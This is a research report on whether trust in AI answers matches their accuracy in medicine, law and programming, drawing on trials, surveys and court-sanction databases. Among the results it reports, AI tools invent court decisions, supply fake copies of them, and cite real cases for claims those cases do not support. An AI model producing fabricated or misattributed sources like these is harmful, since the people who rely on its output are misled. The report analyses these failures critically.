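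Trust affects only the last of these steps, and even there it may not be the problem. Suppose the model suggests three conditions, each with a one-in-three chance of being right, and the patient believes exactly that. The patient's trust is perfectly calibrated, but they will still pick the wrong condition two times in three. Trusting the chatbot more or less wouldn't help, because all three suggestions came from it. The patient needs a way to choose between them, such as a follow-up question or an examination.

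Incomplete descriptions seem to produce poor answers. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 open-ended prompts with missing information, like those of people trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases, and the two groups agreed 34% of the time. If the 34% includes every matching verdict, they disagreed on about two-thirds of the answers. The review doesn't report which group was more likely to judge an answer correct when they disagreed, so these results can't show whether the non-experts trusted the answers too much.

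*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 study with simulated patients, was designed to separate the effect of conversation from the effect of what patients say. Six models diagnosed 1,273 cases based on medical exam questions. Each model's accuracy changed by at most 6 percentage points when it had to get the facts through a conversation instead of answering the question directly. When the simulated patients had cognitive biases, accuracy fell markedly in all six models.

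This makes the patient's account a more likely source of error than the conversation itself, but real patients are probably vaguer than simulated ones. They also pass on other people's opinions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier work in which including reassurance from family or friends in the question led models to recommend less urgent care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 partly to advise people on how soon to see a clinician. Advice to wait too long could delay life-saving treatment, while overly urgent advice mostly leads to an unnecessary visit.

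### What Americans say about accuracy

Most American adults who use chatbots for health information rate it as somewhat accurate. In October 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults "how accurate is the health information you get from" each source they used (*American Trends Panel Wave 182*, 2026). Of the 1,057 people who rated chatbots, 4% chose "extremely accurate", 13% "very", 58% "somewhat", 18% "not too" and 5% "not at all".

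*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) combines the top two answers for chatbots, which come to 18% before rounding. The combined share was 65% for health care providers, 48% for websites such as WebMD and 7% for social media. Chatbots scored much better on convenience, which 48% of their users rated as extremely or very high. Half of all adults said it is at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate.

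These lukewarm ratings don't necessarily contradict Shekar and colleagues' finding that people judged 87% of low-accuracy answers valid. Survey respondents rated chatbots in general, while participants in the experiment judged single answers without being told who wrote them. Someone can believe that chatbots are only somewhat accurate and still find nothing wrong with a particular answer. Like the trust ratings in other surveys, "somewhat accurate" also can't be compared directly with measured accuracy.

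Pew's next survey, in June 2026, asked about helpfulness instead. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and that a quarter used them to work out the cause of symptoms. Of those who used them for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% not helpful. An answer can be helpful because it is quick or free, not only because it is accurate, so the 47% doesn't mean that confidence has risen from 18% the previous autumn.

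The figures for use can't be read as a trend either, because the two surveys asked about it differently. In October 2025, 22% said that they got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, and another 18% said that they rarely did. June's 34% is therefore a rise if the "rarely" group is left out of the October figure, but a fall from 40% if it is included. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the June survey put its yes-or-no questions about health only to people who had already said that they used chatbots.

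### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors should be better placed than patients to judge a medical answer. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, which were based on real patients and had never been made public (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. For each case, both groups had to name three possible diagnoses, list the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole response.

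The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4's own median score on the same cases was 92%.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared when doctors used it. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions or never received them. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors had to write theirs, and only 8 of the 50 used language models every week. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because a finding that a busy doctor knew but didn't write down earned no points.

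Later trials were more favourable to doctors using AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 built to work with doctors on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with this version than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but doctors and the AI together still didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

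People with less knowledge have more to gain from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, while those without one did so 32.4% of the time. For one case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Most of the students with a model must have accepted a diagnosis they wouldn't have thought of themselves, which was right in this case but would be dangerous with a less accurate model.

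### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that researchers in Pakistan ran between June and August 2025 to test how doctors respond to bad advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six invented cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the recommendations unchanged, while the other got a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

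| | Unchanged advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate how much damage the errors did in the three cases that contained them. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it got only about 62% of the first-choice diagnoses right on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors therefore misled a substantial share of the doctors who consulted it, despite their training.

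The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. It also didn't compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so it can't rule out that the training prevented even larger losses.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood diseases, found that less experienced doctors improved when given a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not. Biased answers removed much of the improvement, and showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

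### Both errors in the same doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how the same doctors handled right and wrong advice, without planting any errors. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and passes what it finds to a language model, here Llama-4 Scout. They also saw the passages CORA cited and said whether each one supported CORA's answer. They could then change their own answer.

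The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the corrections may have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of reliance, so the left column covers only questions that the doctor first got wrong and CORA got right. The right column covers only questions that the doctor first got right and CORA got wrong.

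| | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| All such cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Doctor thought a cited passage supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Doctor thought no passage did | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors failed to take good advice at about the same rate as they gave in to bad advice. Because CORA was usually right, they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. The 17 cases may matter more than their number suggests, because they are new errors, whereas a missed correction leaves the patient no worse off than without AI.

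The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those 644 and a right one in 31 of the other 92. They were therefore right in 608 decisions, or 82.6%, about 5 points below what they would have scored by copying CORA every time.

Chanda and colleagues stress the danger of citations that seem to support a wrong answer. The drop in resistance from 92% to 35% is large, but it comes from only 48 decisions. The doctors also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the citations and the correctness of the answers independently.

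The doctors had reason to use the citations, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting passage and 66% of the others. A doctor who switches answers because the citations appear to support the new one will usually benefit, though the SourceCheckup tests described earlier show that medical citations often don't fully support the answer.

The doctors lost more by treating a lack of support as a reason to ignore CORA. In those cases, when exactly one of the two was right, CORA was right 50 times and the doctor 25 times, but the doctors adopted CORA's correct advice only a third of the time. They may have had good reasons to keep their own diagnoses, since a doctor who changes a diagnosis without evidence would find it hard to justify the decision to a patient.

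### Has the gap changed as models improved?

None of these trials tested the leading models of late 2026. The gap between doctors using a model and the model alone was 16 points with GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' trial and 5 points with CORA. That drop isn't a trend, because the newest results come from older or weaker systems and the studies used different tasks. *AI Consilium* also cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with language models did better on average than doctors without them, though the benefit varied widely and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. Overall, doctors now seem to get more out of these models than they did in 2023, but don't reliably outperform them.

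*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, tested an AI in conditions closer to real practice. The AI listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. The study again found signs of overreliance. An early suggestion could also influence which questions the doctor asks, so a wrong one might keep the doctor from uncovering evidence against it.

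Better models won't close the gap between their accuracy and doctors' unless doctors change how they respond to advice. With OpenAI's GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA got 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions right. If doctors used that version and, as in the experiment, still got 90% of questions right when CORA was right and 34% when it was wrong, their accuracy would rise from about 83% to 86%, but the gap would widen from 5 points to 7. The model would have correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions doctors still got wrong, compared with about half in the experiment.

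The change is harder to estimate for patients. Chatbots have become much more accurate since GPT-3, so people who accept nearly every answer will now be wrong less often. The small study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is consistent with this. But patients still have to describe their symptoms and choose among the suggestions, and greater accuracy on complete, well-written cases doesn't help them do either.

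## How well does trust in legal answers track their accuracy?

Researchers have measured what people think of legal answers and how accurate legal answers are, but almost never for the same answers, so whether laypeople trust chatbots too much or too little on legal questions is largely unknown. Law seems to have no equivalent of the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, in which laypeople judged answers that doctors had graded. Partial evidence comes from experiments on legal advice, tests of legal research tools, and court filings that cite invented cases.

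### Advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed UK residents 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from Reddit. Each problem came with a paragraph of advice. GPT-4o wrote half of the paragraphs each person saw, and lawyers wrote the rest. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

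| | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source not named | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source not named | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice. Among those who did know, the difference was not significant. But the evidence that naming the source changed the preference is weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if naming it had an effect as if it had none.

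In a third experiment, another 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or a model had written each paragraph. Their AUC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This is close to the figure Steyvers and colleagues found for telling right answers from wrong ones, but it measures a different ability, since people can recognise a chatbot's style without knowing whether its advice is sound.

Schneiders and colleagues discuss the risks of "overtrust", but they did not evaluate the accuracy of the advice, so their ratings can't show that anyone thought the model was more accurate than it was. If the model's advice was better than the lawyers', people were right to prefer it.

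One of the published examples gives some reason to doubt the model's advice. A council had refused someone permission for a coloured metal fence, and the model advised them to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence of any colour or material needs no planning permission if it is within the height limits, unless the building is listed or the area is protected. Someone who followed the model's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build. But one example can't show whether the model or the lawyers gave better advice overall, and the format was unfamiliar to the lawyers, who rarely advise clients in a single paragraph.

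The researchers suggest that people may have preferred the model's answers because they mistook its more complex language for quality. The lawyers' paragraphs were longer on average (170 words compared with 124), so length doesn't explain the preference.

This study lacks expert grades of the legal advice, which would be fairly cheap to add. The researchers have published all 36 pieces of advice and every participant's ratings, so if independent lawyers graded the advice, anyone could calculate how well participants told good advice from bad. They couldn't calculate calibration error, because the ratings aren't percentages.

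A survey from December 2025 has the same limitation. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) report that 69.0% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on legal matters, including 18.7% who trusted them very much. They surveyed 2,002 adults, but each rated only two of six topics, so about 670 people answered for law. The question didn't specify a model or a kind of legal problem.

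### How lay users check legal advice

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 Reddit posts, written between January 2023 and January 2026, by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. About 17% described checking the AI's advice independently. In 20% of the discussions, people asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while they could still change course.

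These figures could understate how often people check, because someone telling a story on Reddit may not mention it. But some of the checks were weak. In 15 posts, more than half of those that described an independent check, people compared answers from several models. That can expose an error that only one model makes, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Owens and colleagues argue that lay users can judge only whether advice looks as if it will work, not whether it is legally correct, because they turned to AI for the legal expertise they lack.

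Lay users may also get worse answers than lawyers do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that people without legal training often describe their problem in terms of a popular misconception, and that the model may then base its answer on that misconception.

### What legal research tools get wrong

In the best-known accuracy test, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial research tools for lawyers between March and May 2024. The tools work like the AI search tools described earlier, but search a legal database instead of the web. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025.

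The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. They counted it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. Refusals and correct answers without citations for their key claims counted as incomplete.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
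| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, out of accurate and hallucinated answers only | 21% | 44% | 46% |

The last row is derived from the other rows and matters most to a lawyer who has received a complete answer. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI did so by leaving most questions without a complete answer. All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

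The companies had led customers to expect much better. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that searching a database before answering cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the LexisNexis claim could be true if it means only that every link leads to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided, which is an example of the citation support problem described earlier. Westlaw's tool several times cited a real case as support for the opposite of what the court had decided.

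Magesh and colleagues didn't ask lawyers how much they trusted these tools, though a lawyer who believed the advertisements would have overtrusted them. They also graded strictly, failing any answer that contained a false statement. This counted most against Westlaw's tool, whose answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The deliberately awkward questions don't explain the results. The tools did best on the 22 questions with a false premise, partly because the researchers gave credit for refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources. Legal experts supplied those questions, so the result is little evidence that the tools handle lay users' muddled premises well.

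### Newer tests

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis products that compare the laws of all 50 American states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people draw benefits while starting a business. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Random guessing would get about 50%.

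The two products made opposite mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. A "no" from Westlaw therefore deserved much more trust than a "no" from Lexis, and a lawyer would need to know which mistake each tool tends to make.

STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build, scored 83%. The researchers raised its score to 92% after finding that many of its apparent errors were omissions in the answer key, which government lawyers had spent months compiling. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, whose true scores may also be higher. Westlaw's tool had a further disadvantage, because its 300-character limit forced the researchers to cut most of the background to each question.

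Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared AI products with lawyers on 200 American legal research questions, counting an answer as accurate only if nothing in it was incorrect. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), ChatGPT and three specialist products scored within four points of each other and at least matched the lawyers. Alexi, one of the specialist companies, reported on Business Wire that its product was accurate on 80% of questions and the lawyers on 71%. The market leaders did not take part (*Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

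The lawyers in this test made an error in more than a quarter of their answers, so preferring a chatbot's advice isn't clearly a mistake. But they were answering research questions rather than advising clients, and none of these tests used the leading models of late 2026.

### Invented cases in court

Some lawyers file AI answers in court without checking the cases they cite, even though mistakes can have serious consequences and a case can be looked up in minutes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the decisions when challenged and submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty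 on them and their firm.

Lawyers still give courts invented citations after three years of publicity about the problem. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response in a web search. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for fictitious citations in three filings.

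A ruling of 13 November 2026 shows how little a policy or a warning may achieve. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. After learning that quotations in his brief didn't exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Whatever had produced the quotations, the cases were real, so someone had to read them to find the problem, not just confirm that they existed.

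It is possible to estimate how much trust a decision not to check implies. Someone who cares only about the cost should check a citation if

$$p\times q\times L>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the citation is false, $q$ is the chance that someone notices, $L$ is the resulting loss and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose checking takes $50 of a lawyer's time, a false citation costs $5,000, and half of them come to light. Checking is then worthwhile if $p$ is above 2%. A lawyer who skips it is acting as if at least 98% of the citations were genuine.

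But people don't always consider whether an answer is worth checking, and some may prefer not to know whether it's right. The judge in *Mata* found "acts of conscious avoidance" by the lawyers. An invented citation in a filing proves overreliance, because someone followed a wrong answer, but not that the person was confident in it. According to Hicks, most of the known cases involve people representing themselves. They may take much longer to check an answer, because they may not know where to look or how to read a judgment.

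### Why the case counts don't give a rate

Charlotin's database contains decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where AI use remained unconfirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The figure for 2026 was 1,390, with 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

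These figures show that overreliance happens in many courts, but not how often people overrely when they use AI. The count is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{recorded cases}=N\times h\times r\times d$$

$N$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, and $h$ is the share of these in which the AI invents something. The rate of overreliance, $r$, is the share of those filings in which the person fails to remove the invention, and $d$ is the share of the remaining errors that a court notices and that reach the database. If $N$ is 139,000, a count of 1,390 could result from an overreliance rate of 10% or 100%. The rate would be 10% if AI invented something in 10% of filings and every remaining error reached the database. It would be 100% if AI invented something in 2% of filings and half of the errors reached the database.

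None of the four quantities is well known. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* is about how hard it is to establish even how much people use AI in state courts. Counts of court cases with AI problems also depend on who is counting and what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales for 2026, but its count included undisclosed AI use and other problems.

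The fall in Charlotin's quarterly figures is equally hard to interpret. He credits better models and tools, which would lower $h$. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), however, cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. A drop in the number of AI-assisted filings is unlikely to be the cause, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers may be checking more, or judges may have stopped writing about a familiar problem.

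Part of the fall may also be due to a delay in recording. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of these were decided after 17 May, so roughly 180 were older cases that Charlotin had not yet found by then. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

Researchers could estimate how many false citations reach the courts by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including those no judge had questioned. To measure overreliance, they would also need the AI's original answers, because filings don't show the invented cases that lawyers caught and deleted.

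## Do programmers judge AI-written code correctly?

Programmers can often run a piece of code and see within seconds whether it works. They also write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. A lawyer who doubts a citation has to find the case and read it, and patients and litigants rarely get such quick feedback either. One might therefore expect programmers to be unusually good at judging a model's output.

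But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. Suppose a function adds a student's name and age to a database. It may work for every ordinary name and still let an attacker tamper with the database by typing commands in place of a name, a flaw called SQL injection. A programmer who tested it with a few ordinary names would miss the flaw.

### Insecure code that passes its tests

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of small programming tasks that were easy to solve insecurely. Of them, 33 could use an assistant that ran Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table gives the share of each group whose solution was fully secure.

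| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

Over all five tasks, 19% of solutions were secure with AI and 31% without it. Once the researchers controlled for experience and security training and corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference was not significant on any single task, and on all tasks together it fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The abstract therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the AI group's code as "significantly less secure". The article also reports that 36% of the AI group and 7% of the others wrote database code open to SQL injection, but its table gives the second figure as 21%, which would make that difference non-significant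 too.

On every task, people with AI still rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the AI group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those whose code was secure. The gap was similar for signing a message, but only one person with AI solved that task securely. Trust may have led people to skip checks, or people who knew about security may have noticed the assistant's mistakes and trusted it less.

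Feedback can reassure programmers that code works without showing whether it is secure. One participant got code from the assistant for signing a message, but it failed to run because a line was missing. The participant used the error message to find and fix the problem, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. The code worked correctly but was insecure, and neither the error message nor the tests concerned security.

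Codex is long out of date, and other early research found a smaller effect on security. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs among people who used an AI assistant to write C. C was also the language of the one task in which Perry and colleagues' AI group did no worse. But security is still a problem with newer AI tools. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied people using them for real work, reports that AI-written code introduced more vulnerabilities. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) finds that developers still have high trust in their assistants despite little evidence that the assistants are competent at security.

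### Wrong answers to programming questions

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one false statement. The rate was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed.

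Only 2% of the errors in the code itself were syntax errors, which a computer normally rejects before the program runs. Logic errors made up 48%, and in 39% ChatGPT had misused functions from existing software or invented ones. An invented function fails as soon as the program calls it, but code with faulty logic can run without an error message and produce the wrong result.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with the ones accepted on Stack Overflow. The programmers had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. They could search most of the web and run the code, and all of them tried out at least part of one answer. Even so, they missed the errors in wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said they had made such mistakes because the answer seemed logical, thorough and easy to read.

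In experiments where people couldn't check the model's work, they typically accepted more than half of its wrong answers. The programmers accepted a smaller share, as one would expect if checking helps, but that figure probably comes from only about 35 judgments, and the programmers had about two minutes per answer. Someone fixing their own program would usually have more time and more reason to be careful.

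Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. This is weak evidence that they favored wrong answers, because about 63% of all ChatGPT's answers in the study were wrong, and the difference could easily be chance with only about 20 such preferences. Participants did notice a difference in correctness overall, rating the human answers 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21.

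### Faster or slower?

Programmers also have beliefs about how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested these beliefs in a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and a task took about two hours. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor called Cursor. The researchers measured

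$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}}-1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, developers believed they had taken 80 minutes with it, but they had taken 119. The measured slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, but that range excludes any time saved.

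Each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and barely changed their mind. That is understandable because nobody did the same task both ways, so a developer who used AI could see that the code worked but not how long it would have taken to write by hand.

These beliefs are about usefulness, which depends partly on accuracy but also on the time developers spend writing prompts, waiting, and fixing the AI's code. A developer could know exactly how often the code is wrong and still misjudge how long it takes to fix. The trial is therefore not direct evidence that developers overestimated the code's accuracy. It does suggest that they chose to rely on AI when it didn't save time, since they were free to ignore it on any task. Some may have accepted a delay in exchange for easier work.

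METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more recent tools. AI made the returning developers an estimated 18% faster and the new ones 4% faster. The margins of error run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both include no effect. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the returning developers' result as "essentially unchanged", apparently because the minus sign that marks a speed-up was overlooked.

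In the new trial, between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Since AI should help most on tasks like these, METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. It calls the data "very weak evidence" of the speed-up's size and is redesigning the study.

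The slowdown thus applies to the tools of early 2025. METR hasn't reported whether developers have become better at estimating AI's effect after finishing a task, and it still warns that their claims of very large speed-ups can be unreliable. However, developers may be slightly able to tell which tasks AI will speed up more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% over the whole sample. This difference is small compared with the margins of error in METR's own estimates.

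### Low trust and daily use

According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, Stack Overflow's annual developer survey found that the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%. Part of that fall may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) mentions, in discussing a similar drop among students, that the 2025 survey added a neutral option.

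Stack Overflow (2026) changed the question again, asking how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents as part of their work, and 14,304 people answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
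| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that involve some trust and reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. (The Decoder gives 33% for the same 2025 survey.) The two years aren't comparable, because someone who trusts AI only for output they can check could well have said in 2025 that they didn't trust its accuracy. The 2026 figures are consistent with either a rise or a fall in trust. As Our World in Data points out, the respondents also aren't a random sample of developers, since Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list.

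Meanwhile, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. This may look inconsistent with limited trust, but a tool can be worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose writing some code by hand takes time $w$, and getting the AI's version and checking it takes time $c$. If the AI is right with probability $p$, and the programmer throws away wrong code and starts again by hand, trying the AI first saves time on average when

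$$c+(1-p)\,w<w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{w}$$

If writing the code takes an hour and trying the AI takes ten minutes, the AI is worth trying whenever it is right more than one time in six. A developer who expects it to be right half the time should therefore use it constantly but check everything it produces. The 48% who trust output that they can easily verify seem to describe a similar policy.

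The calculation assumes that the check finds every fault. If the AI's code is right 70% of the time, and programmers accept all of the right code and 39% of the wrong code (the rate at which Kabir and colleagues' participants missed errors), about 14% of the code they accept is wrong. So a developer who distrusts AI in general and checks everything can still overrely on it. A survey that finds low trust therefore can't rule out overreliance, and it can't show undertrust either without a measure of the code's accuracy.

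*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but kept only 52% of them in the end. An experiment that recorded only the first decision would have overstated how much they relied on the AI.

### More code than anyone can read

Since 2025, developers have increasingly handed whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run programs and decide what to do next. In 41% of the cases in *SWE-chat*, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that people saved to their projects. Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. A developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) had gone from a few hundred lines of code a week to 10,000–20,000.

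In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. To check the code, 63% compared the result with the requirements and 56% looked through the changes. Only 38% relied on automated tests. These tests are the main advantage code has over other kinds of AI output, and they are the one check that doesn't get much slower as the code grows.

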